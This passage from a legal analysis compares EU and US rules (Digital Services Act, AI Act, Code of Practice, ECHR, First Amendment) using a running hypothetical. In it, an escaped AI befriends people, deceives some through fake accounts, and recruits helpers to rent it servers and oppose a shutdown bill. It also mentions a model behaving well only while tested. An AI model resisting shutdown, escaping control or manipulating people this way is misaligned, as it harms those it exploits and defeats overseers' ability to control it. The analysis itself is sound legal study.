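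On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE). OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), up from 120.4 million in October 2025. Companies count their own users, as Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* points out, but OpenAI's figure is more than three times the threshold, so a moderate error would not have changed the designation. The duties begin in January 2027, when OpenAI's first risk assessment is due.

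Before the designation, lawyers discussed whether a chatbot could be a search engine. Article 3(j) defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the definition should depend on what the service does, so that an answer written from several websites counts as a search result just as a list of links does. The Commission's decision is consistent with that argument.

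It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. Search Engine Journal reads it as designating ChatGPT itself, because the Commission treats a service that answers questions as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say the duties now apply to the search function. They add that Snapchat was designated for its social network and not its messaging. Most people use ChatGPT through its chat interface, which does not necessarily search the web, and the Commission calls the product a "hybrid service".

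Vermeulen and Lemoine also suggest that the chat function might be covered because Article 34 requires a company to assess its service "and its related systems", which would close the gap. This seems the better reading, at least for risks that come from the model. The same model writes the answer whether or not it has just searched the web, so a tendency to flatter users would be present in both cases. An assessment confined to searches would examine only part of the model's behaviour.

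The scope of the duties would determine which persuasion risks OpenAI has to examine. If they covered only search, it would have to examine which sources ChatGPT picks when someone asks about the shutdown bill. If they covered the chat function too, it would also have to examine whether ChatGPT could form a long friendship with a user and then ask that user for help. Outside researchers would gain some access in both cases. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the Act to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

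The designation applies to the service, so it would not cover a copy of the model that had escaped to a rented server. In the running case, the Act would apply to that copy only through the platforms where it opened accounts.

### The fine on X

The Commission issued its first fine under the Act on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. According to *Brussels Fines Musk’s X €120M, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown* (Jahangir, 2025), the Commission found that X had deceived users with its paid blue checkmark, failed to keep a working public archive of advertisements, and blocked researchers from public data.

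The Commission did not publish its decision on X, but the Republican-led judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives did so in January 2026. Fabbri (2026) describes the reasoning in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. Twitter's checkmark had shown that the company had confirmed who held an account. X kept the design but sold the badge to anonymous subscribers, and its human reviews took an average of 53 to 79 seconds each. X also ranked subscribers' replies higher, so buyers got more attention as well as an appearance of authenticity.

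This part of the case bears most directly on AI persuasion. In variant B, the AI could pay for checkmarks and appear in other people's conversations as a verified person. A rule against misleading badges would make that harder, and a regulator can enforce it without judging what any account posts. But the rule only addresses false signals from the platform, so it would not stop an AI from inventing a nurse called Anna and writing to people as her without a badge.

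The fine tested the Act's more precise rules, on interface design, advertising records and data access, but not its much vaguer duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. It ended a two-year process, according to *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026). X then had 60 working days to say how it would deal with the checkmark, and 90 to submit a plan for the other two breaches.

TikTok avoided a fine over its advertising archive by agreeing to change it. The Commission can make such commitments binding, which is quicker than reaching a contested decision. A platform that wanted to keep its access to the European market might well make a similar commitment to improve its detection of linked accounts.

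### Romania's annulled election

The closest real case to a covert persuasion campaign is the Romanian presidential election of 2024. Călin Georgescu, a surprise far-right independent candidate, won the first round on 24 November. Romanian authorities then sent the Commission classified documents that, according to Dumitrescu's *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*, described massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok amplified by bots. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the result in December.

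The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024, just over three weeks after the vote. Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports that the Commission is examining TikTok's political advertising policies, how its recommendation system handled coordinated manipulation and automated accounts, and whether the company took enough account of local conditions and the Romanian language. The question is whether TikTok prepared properly, so the Commission does not have to decide which videos were true or show that the campaign changed the result.

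TikTok reported in April 2025 that it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romanian audiences in 2024, and more than 5,500 pieces of election-related content since late October, according to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România*. The company's own figures are hard to judge without knowing how many networks it missed.

The investigation was still open in October 2026, almost 22 months after it began. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission had first had to analyse the evidence and that this was not a case to open overnight. Dima (2026), in *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România*, also quotes him as saying that every other European election now contributes evidence. That may lead to a stronger decision, but it also gives the Commission a reason to continue investigating. Romania reran its presidential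 election in May 2025, so any decision will come too late to affect the contest that prompted the investigation.

The remedy that affected the election came from a national court, which cancelled the votes of millions of people, most of whom presumably had nothing to do with any bot network. A platform that had found the campaign early could have removed the accounts and left the votes alone.

### Two tests of the risk duties in 2026

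The Commission has moved further against TikTok on mental health. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay were addictive and that TikTok had done too little about them. In November it announced a similar preliminary finding about the "rabbit hole" effect, in which a user who watches videos about depression or body image gets more and more of them (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

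Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that the Commission thinks TikTok failed to assess this effect adequately and that its safeguards are ineffective. The Commission wants TikTok to redesign the feed. TikTok calls the Commission's statements fundamentally inaccurate and can contest them before any final decision.

These cases do apply Articles 34 and 35, so they show how demanding the Commission intends to be. Describing a risk and listing safeguards is not enough, because the Commission also checks whether the safeguards work. If it took the same approach to covert recruitment, it could ask a platform for evidence that its bot detection finds networks like the AI's.

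In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse this way. None of X's three yearly risk reports had assessed Grok, although the Act requires companies to assess a feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on their risks. The Commission is investigating.

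Vergnolle asks what regulators can hope to achieve on more contested harms if they cannot enforce the rules here. The question is fair because the images were plainly illegal and X's own product made them. A persuasive AI that outsiders deployed on X would be harder to foresee, and most of its output would be lawful.

### Do the duties censor indirectly?

The American government's main objections to the Act are that it is censorship and an attack on American companies. The day before the Commission fined X, Vice-President JD Vance accused Brussels of "attacking American companies over garbage". The administration also announced closer checks on skilled-worker visa applicants who had worked in content moderation or fact-checking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the EU would have to change its digital rules to get a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs. Vergnolle describes continuing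 American pressure on the EU to scale back enforcement.

The censorship argument is worth taking seriously. A company can be fined up to 6% of its turnover if the Commission thinks it has done too little about a risk as vague as harm to civic discourse, so its safest course may be to remove or hide more lawful speech than anyone has asked it to. The possible measures in the preamble include ending advertising revenue for specific information and making authoritative sources more visible. If an American official with similar powers pressed a platform to demote lawful political posts, a court would ask whether this was coercion under *Vullo*.

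Defenders of the Act reply that it regulates platforms' systems, not individual posts. This is convincing for the fine on X, which concerned badges, an archive and data access. Alaphilippe, of EU DisinfoLab, complains that the Commission made the censorship claims harder to rebut by refusing to publish the decision. The Commission told his group that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. He is right that withholding the decision was a mistake, because the text would have helped the Commission.

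The reply is less complete for the cases about feeds. A rabbit hole is a fault in a ranking system, but it does harm only because of what the videos show. Few people would worry about an endless feed of woodworking videos. Judge Davila drew a similar distinction in his order on feeds for minors in California, and critics found the distinction unconvincing. A regulator can tell a company to change its ranking without naming any video, but it still has to judge which kinds of content do harm.

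Elections are the hardest area. A check on automated accounts can be neutral between candidates, but a check on "misleading" political content may not be. Regnier said the Commission does not care who wins elections. But in August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, wrote to Elon Musk hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. He reminded Musk of X's duties and warned that the EU would use all its powers, including interim measures. The Commission said it had not agreed to the letter's timing or wording. Under the American test, the letter looks a lot like jawboning, because an official with regulatory authority linked a political broadcast to possible penalties.

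The Act contains protections against this kind of misuse. Measures must be proportionate, companies must give particular weight to free expression, courts can review the Commission's decisions, and users can challenge wrongful removals cheaply. These protections work best when somebody notices a specific removal, but a user may never learn that a platform has ranked a post lower. The American complaint is therefore strongest when it concerns pressure on platforms to demote lawful political speech. It is a weak objection to the duties to find fake accounts, keep records or give researchers access to data.

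In the running case, the safest approach for the Commission would be to ask how a platform finds accounts controlled by one AI, without judging the quality of the AI's arguments. American law would probably not let a government impose the whole cycle on a feed, because *Moody* protects platforms' editorial choices. European law allows more regulation of this kind, within the European Convention on Human Rights' limits on restricting expression.

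### A yearly assessment against a fast campaign

Suppose a social network finishes its yearly assessment in August, and the AI opens its first accounts there the following March. By the next assessment, the AI will have had five months to make friends and ask for favours, and the fifty people it needed may already have rented servers for it. The assessment might then describe the campaign only after it had succeeded. The public might not read about it for months after that, because the company can wait for the audit before publishing.

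An assessment can affect how well a platform is able to respond to a campaign, though it cannot catch one in progress. If the August assessment had considered AI systems that recruit people, the platform might have had software to find linked accounts, a limit on messages to strangers and staff ready to act on a warning. Article 35 also mentions cooperation between platforms, which would help them trace a network of accounts spread across several services. How much the yearly cycle helps therefore depends on whether someone at the company anticipated the right danger, and X's reports on its own chatbot give little reassurance about that.

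Some powers under the Act can work faster. Most of them depend on something illegal or on a failure by the platform.

| Power | What has to happen first | Use against the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The platform applies its own rules | Nothing, if its terms already ban such accounts | Fastest; covers every variant |
| A national authority orders the removal of specific content | The content must be illegal | Variant C's job offers and variant B's fraudulent requests for money |
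| The Commission orders interim measures | It must open a case, find a likely breach by the platform and show a risk of serious damage to users | Little use if the platform has done its duty |
| The Commission declares a crisis under Article 36 | The board recommends it; public security or health is under serious threat | Possible if the AI is clearly dangerous, but the platform chooses the measures |
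| A court temporarily blocks the platform | Other powers have failed, and the breach involves a crime that threatens life or safety | Out of proportion in almost any version of the case |

The crisis procedure would be slow to respond to an uncontrolled AI, because the Commission would need evidence that the AI was a serious threat to public security, and in the early weeks it would see only several thousand friendly accounts. By the time the danger was obvious, many of the AI's helpers would already have done what it wanted. Voluntary crisis protocols, which the Act encourages platforms to draw up in advance, could save some time because they give each company a contact person.

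The running case fits the Act badly in two ways. The first is its size, since the duties concern systemic risks and fifty people are a tiny fraction of a platform's users. The better reading is that the risk still counts, because under the preamble companies should consider whether harm would be irreversible as well as how many people it would affect, and an AI that had secured its own servers could be very hard to stop. But a company could reasonably conclude that the risk was too small to matter. Companies would probably not adopt the better reading unless the Commission told them to, which it could do in guidelines under Article 35.

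The second is that most of the AI's persuasion happens in private. The Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads information to the public, which is why the Commission could designate Snapchat's social network without its messaging. A private chat on a designated network might still count as a related system, as Vermeulen and Lemoine argue for ChatGPT's chat function. If it does not, the platform would have to examine how the AI meets people in public posts and comments, but could ignore the months of private messages that follow.

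In variant A, the platform could ban accounts that nobody is responsible for, and the Commission could criticise it for having no policy on them. The Commission could not order the platform to delete honest messages about the shutdown bill, because those messages are legal. If the platform closed the accounts, the AI could move its friends to email or to a service with fewer than 45 million users in the EU, neither of which would need a yearly assessment.

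## European law on manipulative AI and on restricting expression

If an AI moves its conversations with people it has befriended from a large platform to email, most of the Digital Services Act no longer applies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 may still apply, because it regulates AI systems and models whatever channel they use. It bans some manipulative techniques and requires developers of the most capable models to look for manipulation risks before release. Both rules can limit expression, so they must satisfy European guarantees of free speech, which give governments more room to restrict it than the First Amendment does.

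### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act has applied since February 2025. The European Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, which work on people without their noticing. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A practice is illegal only if it meets four conditions, which the Commission explains in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. In the Commission's examples, the ban covers a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam, but not a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking.

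First, someone must place the system on the EU market, put it into service or use it there. Both chatbots meet this condition.

The system must also use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. According to the Commission, manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting their biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The scam uses a deceptive technique, and the smoking chatbot uses a subliminal one.

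The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. It must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The scam meets this condition because its victim sends money under a false belief about who is asking. The smokers' chatbot arguably meets it too, because they may change their habits in response to cues they never noticed.

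Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm to the person or to others, or be reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the Commission weighs how severe, widespread and reversible it is and how vulnerable the victims are. Losing one's savings would normally be enough. The discomfort of giving up cigarettes is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it, so the smoking chatbot does not meet this condition and is outside the ban.

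National authorities enforce Article 5 and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines do not bind these authorities, but they are likely to follow them. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has already set out the same conditions in *Prohibited practices*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

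American courts would have trouble with much of this. One of the European Commission's examples of manipulation is an AI that uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages and causes significant harm. Apart from the harm, that is close to what Vermont tried to restrict in *Sorrell*. The Act's preamble also refers to techniques that "subvert or impair" a person's autonomy, decision-making or free choice. California's definition of a dark pattern uses nearly the same words, and the Ninth Circuit thought a ban based on that definition was probably too vague.

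The Commission tries to clarify what the ban covers by exempting lawful persuasion, which it describes as being open about the system's objectives, giving accurate and relevant information, and letting people judge it for themselves. Few political campaigns would meet that standard, since campaigners rarely volunteer facts that hurt their case. In practice, the harm condition does more to keep ordinary politics out of the ban, because changing one's vote is not a financial or psychological injury.

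### An AI with nobody in charge

Article 5 covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. The Commission mentions models that learn manipulation from their training data or because training rewarded it. It also gives an example that fits a misaligned AI, a system that recognises when someone is testing it, behaves well until the test ends and then resumes its earlier behaviour.

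It is hard to find someone to hold responsible under the Act. The Act places duties on providers, who develop a system and bring it to market or into service, and on deployers, who use it under their own authority. The AI in the running case is neither a provider nor a deployer. The friend who rents it a server is probably not one either, because the Commission understands authority as taking responsibility for how a system is used, and the friend does not decide what the AI does. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, unless they are committing a crime.

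The developer might still be responsible. If the AI escaped from a product already on sale, a regulator could ask whether the developer should have foreseen the manipulation and whether it had taken reasonable precautions. If the AI escaped during testing, before anyone had released it or put it to use, the Act's exemption for research and development might apply, regardless of how the AI treats the people it befriends.

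A companion rule in Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Lonely people may well be the most promising targets for a manipulative AI, but the Commission does not count loneliness as a vulnerability under this rule because anyone can experience it. It accepts that Article 5(1)(a) may cover an AI that exploits loneliness, if that rule's other conditions are met.

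### Duties on the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and often power many products. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from those capabilities. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the detailed rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

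Those detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by independent experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

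According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It highlights long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. The definition includes persuasion, although Article 5 exempts lawful persuasion. The difference makes sense because Article 5 prohibits conduct, while the Code requires signatories to assess what a model could do in the wrong circumstances.

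For each risk, a signatory works through a cycle:

1. It writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.
2. It tests the model and gathers other evidence, such as past incidents.
3. It estimates the risk and compares it with limits it has set in advance.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again.

A signatory must complete the cycle before it releases a model, and run lighter tests throughout the model's life. It must also estimate when its models will pass the highest risk level they have reached so far. It chooses its own limits, but must justify them in a written framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The signatories are still working out what this means for manipulation. CADE's *GPAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce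 of signatories has discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios.

The Code restores some of the controls that AI companies had adopted voluntarily and then dropped. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability in April 2025, but it signed the Code that summer and so has to assess harmful manipulation again.

The running case fits the definition of harmful manipulation poorly, because fifty friends are not a large population. The legislators who receive their letters may be high-stakes decision-makers, but the AI reaches them only through the friends. The definition of loss of control fits much better, since it covers models that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down. A developer that assessed the two risks separately could miss the danger that a model might use friendship to escape human control. If a model copied its own weights to an outside computer, a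 signatory would have five days from learning of it to send the AI Office a first report.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers. It can demand documents, test models, and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As under the Digital Services Act, the Commission must hear a company's reply before fining it, so enforcement is likely to start slowly. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

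### When Europe allows limits on speech

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires 46 countries, including the United Kingdom, to protect free expression, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces it. Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects free expression. It binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law. The EU's courts in Luxembourg enforce the Charter and must protect any right that also appears in the Convention at least as strongly as the Convention does.

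Both courts apply similar tests to a restriction. It must have a basis in law clear enough for people to foresee what is forbidden. It must serve a legitimate aim, such as national security, public safety, preventing crime or protecting the rights of others. And it must be necessary, meaning that it meets a real and pressing need and goes no further than that need requires. Under the Charter, a restriction also may not destroy the essence of the right.

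American courts first ask whether a rule depends on what people say, and if it does, they usually strike it down. European courts consider the content of the speech when they decide whether a restriction is necessary. They protect political speech most strongly, but a ban on some of it can survive. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the Strasbourg court voted nine to eight to uphold a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, which had stopped an animal-rights group from broadcasting an advertisement about the treatment of primates. The majority accepted that broadcasting has an especially powerful effect, and that without a ban rich groups could dominate the debate. *Sorrell* and *Moody* would make it very hard to rely on either reason in the United States.

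European courts are more cautious about punishing individuals for false statements. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), a lawyer was convicted after handing out copies of a forged newspaper report that the president had died, shortly before an election. The European Court of Human Rights found that the conviction violated Article 10, partly because nobody had proved that he knew the report was false.

A narrower French law, passed in 2018, lets a judge act within 48 hours against false claims during the three months before a national election. The claims must be likely to distort the vote, and someone must be spreading them deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. France's Constitutional Council upheld the law on condition that the falsehood and the risk to the vote are both obvious. A lie about a candidate spread by several thousand AI accounts would be a strong case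 for a court order. The lie that the shutdown bill would switch off hospital equipment would qualify only if it threatened an upcoming election, because the law does not cover ordinary legislation.

### The ban on RT France

One European decision on propaganda concerns RT France, a French broadcaster funded by the Russian state. On 1 March 2022, less than a week after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, banned RT from broadcasting anywhere in the EU. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 132/22* (2022), the Council argued that Russia was using media outlets under its control to distort the facts and destabilise Europe. RT France claimed that the ban violated its freedom of expression, its right to a defence, its freedom to do business and the rule against discrimination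 by nationality.

The General Court of the European Union rejected all of these claims in its *Judgment of the General Court* (2022). According to the law firm Elvinger Hoss's summary, *EU General Court confirms certain sanctions in the context of Ukrainian crisis*, the court reasoned that television can strongly influence public opinion, so the EU could restrict large-scale media support for Russia's aggression if the restriction served the general interest and was proportionate. It also found that the ban was temporary and reversible, and that the situation was too urgent for the Council to hear RT France first. In March 2025 the same court dismissed a challenge by three Dutch internet providers to the bans on Russian outlets, according to *CJEU Case T-307/22*, a page from the EU's fundamental-rights agency (FRA).

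Media-law scholars Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022) call the judgment in *RT France v. Council* arguably "a deeply-problematic application" of the law on free expression. Their concern is justified, because a group of governments, not a court or an independent media regulator, shut down an entire broadcaster for the side it took in a war. The US Supreme Court would treat that as viewpoint discrimination, and in *TikTok* it avoided endorsing even the milder argument that a foreign power might secretly alter a feed.

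The General Court relied on the existence of a war, a hostile state's control of the channel and a record of what the channel had broadcast. With an AI acting for itself, only a comparable record might exist, so the decision would not justify banning the AI merely because it opposes a bill. A state that used the same AI to spread war propaganda would be in a position much closer to Russia's.

### Whether states must protect elections

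*Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025) concerns what governments must do, rather than what they may do, as in *RT France*. Three members of the British parliament, Ben Bradshaw, Caroline Lucas and Alyn Smith, complained that their government had failed to investigate credible reports of Russian interference in elections and had no effective legal framework to prevent it. They relied on the right to free elections in the first protocol to the Convention.

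The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that the United Kingdom had not violated the right to free elections (Irish Legal News, *UK did not violate right to free elections*). Under the Court's *Judgment concerning the United Kingdom* (2025), countries have considerable latitude in how they respond to such threats. The Court found shortcomings in the government's first response, but later investigations and new legislation had largely made up for them.

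But the Court also accepted, for the first time, that disinformation and foreign interference can affect the right to free elections. According to the journal article *Disinformation, foreign interference and the right to free elections before the ECtHR*, a state may have to act when there is a real risk that interference will deprive the right of its "very essence". The applicants' solicitors, Leigh Day, welcomed the Court's statement that states "should not remain passive" against such threats. The Court added that governments must balance any measures against freedom of expression. De Naeyer (2026) concludes in *The Bradshaw Show* that neither side really won. The judgment became final in December 2025, when the Court refused to refer the case to its Grand Chamber.

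American constitutional law imposes no comparable duty, because it generally does not require the government to protect people from private actors. The European duty is weak. A government that investigated an AI's interference in an election and strengthened its laws would probably have done enough, even if the AI's accounts stayed open. The duty also concerns elections, so it would hardly apply to a campaign against one bill.

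### The right to receive AI output

In the United States, much of the argument about AI output is about whether anyone with rights is speaking. That question matters less under international law, according to *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026). Aswad, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, argues that the global standard on free expression protects people's right to seek and receive information of any kind, including generative AI output, and to share that output as part of their own speech. A government that restricts AI output must therefore meet the usual conditions for limiting speech, and companies that offer general-purpose AI should respect the right too.

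The Convention supports much of this argument, because Article 10 expressly includes the right to receive information. The Strasbourg court enforced this right in *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi v. Sweden* (2008), ruling in favour of a family who lost their rented home because they refused to take down a satellite dish that brought them programmes in Arabic and Farsi. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also starts from the Convention's protection of expression.

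An older ruling, *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), weakens Aswad's reading. In it, the Court described the right to receive information as protecting access to information that others are willing to share. "Others" presumably meant people, and no European court has decided whether the word can include an AI. A judge who took it to mean only people would come close to the view in the Knight Institute essay, which doubts that a right to listen exists without a human speaker. Aswad's reading fits the purpose of the right better, since the family in Sweden would have lost just as much if a machine had produced some of the programmes.

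Her theory gives the AI's friends a right, but a government can still limit it through a clear law that has a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. Salib would reach a similar result in the United States through his weaker standard for listeners, which requires much less of the government.

### Variant A in Europe and the United States

In the table below, the rules that no court has tested rest on an assessment of the cases above.

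| Measure | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ban honest AI messages against the shutdown bill | Probably fails as unnecessary | Fails as viewpoint-based |
| Close accounts because nobody is responsible for the AI | Probably allowed under a clear law | Probably allowed under a content-neutral law |
| Ban AI manipulation that causes serious harm | In force under Article 5 | A broad ban could be too vague; suits over proven harm are safer |
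| Make developers test for harmful manipulation before release | Required for the most capable models | Untested; developers could claim editorial discretion |
| Shut down a foreign state's propaganda outlet | Upheld in *RT France* | Not settled; the Court upheld the TikTok law on data grounds |
| Order quick action against mass automated lies before an election | Possible in France | Probably fails after *Alvarez* |

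Europe's additional powers do less against variant A than the table might suggest. Because the AI tells the truth, the rules on deception don't apply. A regulator might still call its friendships a manipulative technique, since it spends weeks building trust before it mentions that it needs a server. The European Commission expects a lawful persuader to be open about its objectives. The case would then depend on the harm condition. A friend who gave away her savings or became dependent on the AI might have suffered significant harm, but one who wrote to a legislator would not have.

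Variant A would also break a European disclosure rule, although it could comply with many American ones. It admits to being an AI only when asked, whereas Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know from the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. But that duty also falls on the provider, so it has little effect on a copy that has escaped.

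A European government would need a specific law to close the AI's accounts, because neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act covers honest messages from an AI that nobody runs. A law against AI systems that nobody is responsible for would have a legitimate aim, and the government could show that closing the accounts was necessary because a warning or a label would not stop the AI from acquiring servers. The friends would lose a companion but could still read and repeat all its arguments. Such a law would probably pass the test under the Convention, but the EU, like the United States, has no general law of this kind.

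The larger difference between European and American law is in what regulators can do before an AI has written to anyone. The European Commission can already ask a developer how it tested a model for manipulation and loss of control, and can keep the model off the market if the answer is seriously inadequate. An American legislature could probably require tests for loss of control, but would have a much harder time defending a requirement to make the model less persuasive.

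## Speech law applied to cyber and weapons defences

Free-speech law does not limit defences that concern what people do, such as a DNA firm refusing an order or an engineer locking an intruder out of a network. It can limit rules about technical information, such as a weapon design or a program that breaks into computers, and rules about what an AI model may tell its users. American courts treat acts, information and model output so differently that no single answer covers all cyber defences or all weapons defences.

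### Acts

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation or to deliberately damage one by sending it code. Another federal statute bans possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, which checks the background of everyone with access.

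None of these rules depends on what anyone says, so a court would not normally apply even intermediate scrutiny. Identity checks on buyers are also easy to defend, even though Ohio could not make Margaret McIntyre put her name on a leaflet. American pharmacies generally have to see identification and record the buyer's name before they sell cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which people use to make methamphetamine. A law requiring DNA firms to identify their customers and screen every order would work in the same way.

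In April 2021 a federal court in Texas let the FBI delete, without first telling the owners, malicious code that hackers had left on hundreds of privately owned email servers. The legal questions in that case were about search warrants, but an order to delete the AI's messages from its friends' phones would raise very different ones.

Free-speech law becomes relevant when an intrusion law is too broad. Academics who wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles feared prosecution because the sites' terms banned false accounts. In 2018 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., let their First Amendment claim proceed, and in 2020 he decided that breaking a website's terms was not a crime under the Act. On that reading, the AI's fake accounts in variant B are not hacking either.

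### Publishing dangerous information

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on the principle behind the hydrogen bomb. Morland had no security clearance and said he had worked from public sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapons design as secret no matter who works it out. In *United States v. Progressive*, federal trial judge Robert Warren of Wisconsin barred publication while the case continued. He accepted that this was a prior restraint but thought the possible harm was grave enough to justify it.

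Six months later a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher that covered much of the same ground. The government dropped the case and the magazine ran the article. No appeals court ruled on Warren's order, so it is weak authority. The Supreme Court had also refused in 1971 to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren's order was weak in practice too, since a single publication elsewhere made it pointless.

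The law is firmer when the publisher means to help a criminal. In 1993 a contract killer murdered three people in Maryland after studying *Hit Man*, a manual published by Paladin Enterprises. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding the murders. Paladin sought an early ruling on its free-speech defence and, for that purpose only, conceded that it had intended the book to help criminals. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit, because detailed help with a crime is different from the abstract advocacy that *Brandenburg* protects. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Paladin settled in 1999. The ruling binds federal courts in five states, but it rests on a concession that few publishers would make.

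Congress wrote a similar idea into a criminal statute in 1999. The statute prohibits teaching someone how to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about it, if the person intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the particular recipient intends to use it that way. It does not cover a chemistry lecturer or publisher who has no such intent or knowledge. Intent can be hard to prove. In 2007 a San Diego jury could not reach a verdict in the trial of Rodney Coronado, an environmental activist who had explained at a public talk how he once made a fire-setting device. He later pleaded guilty. The statute remains in force, and its intent requirement is the main reason to expect it to survive a challenge. A ban on publishing the same information regardless of the publisher's purpose would face strict scrutiny.

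European law draws the line in roughly the same place as American law, with Britain as a large exception. A 2017 EU directive requires member states to punish people who give weapons instruction knowing that the recipient means to use it for terrorism, and a 2013 directive covers people who distribute hacking tools with criminal intent. Britain also makes it a crime to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Its courts have limited this to material that by its nature calls for an explanation, so a railway timetable does not count. An American court would be very unlikely to accept a ban on possession that did not require proof of intent.

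Intent-based rules raise the same problem with AI as the incitement exception. A developer presumably hopes that its model will refuse to explain how to make a weapon, and usually nobody at the company has read the conversation, so nobody there knows what the user intends.

### Code that does something

American courts have argued for more than 25 years about whether publishing a computer program is speech. Unlike a manual, which does nothing until somebody follows it, a program can do its work without anyone understanding it.

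The dispute began with encryption. In the 1990s anyone who wanted to publish encryption software online needed an export licence. As Krause (2026) recounts in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a ruling of the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, two professors challenged this rule:

- In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that encryption source code, the version of a program that people can read, was expressive because cryptographers used it to test and exchange ideas. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, which became moot, so *Bernstein* is not a precedent.
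- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers communicate through it as musicians do through a score. Since code also makes machines do things, the court called for intermediate scrutiny. It did not decide whether the export rules were valid. *Junger* is still good law in the Sixth Circuit.

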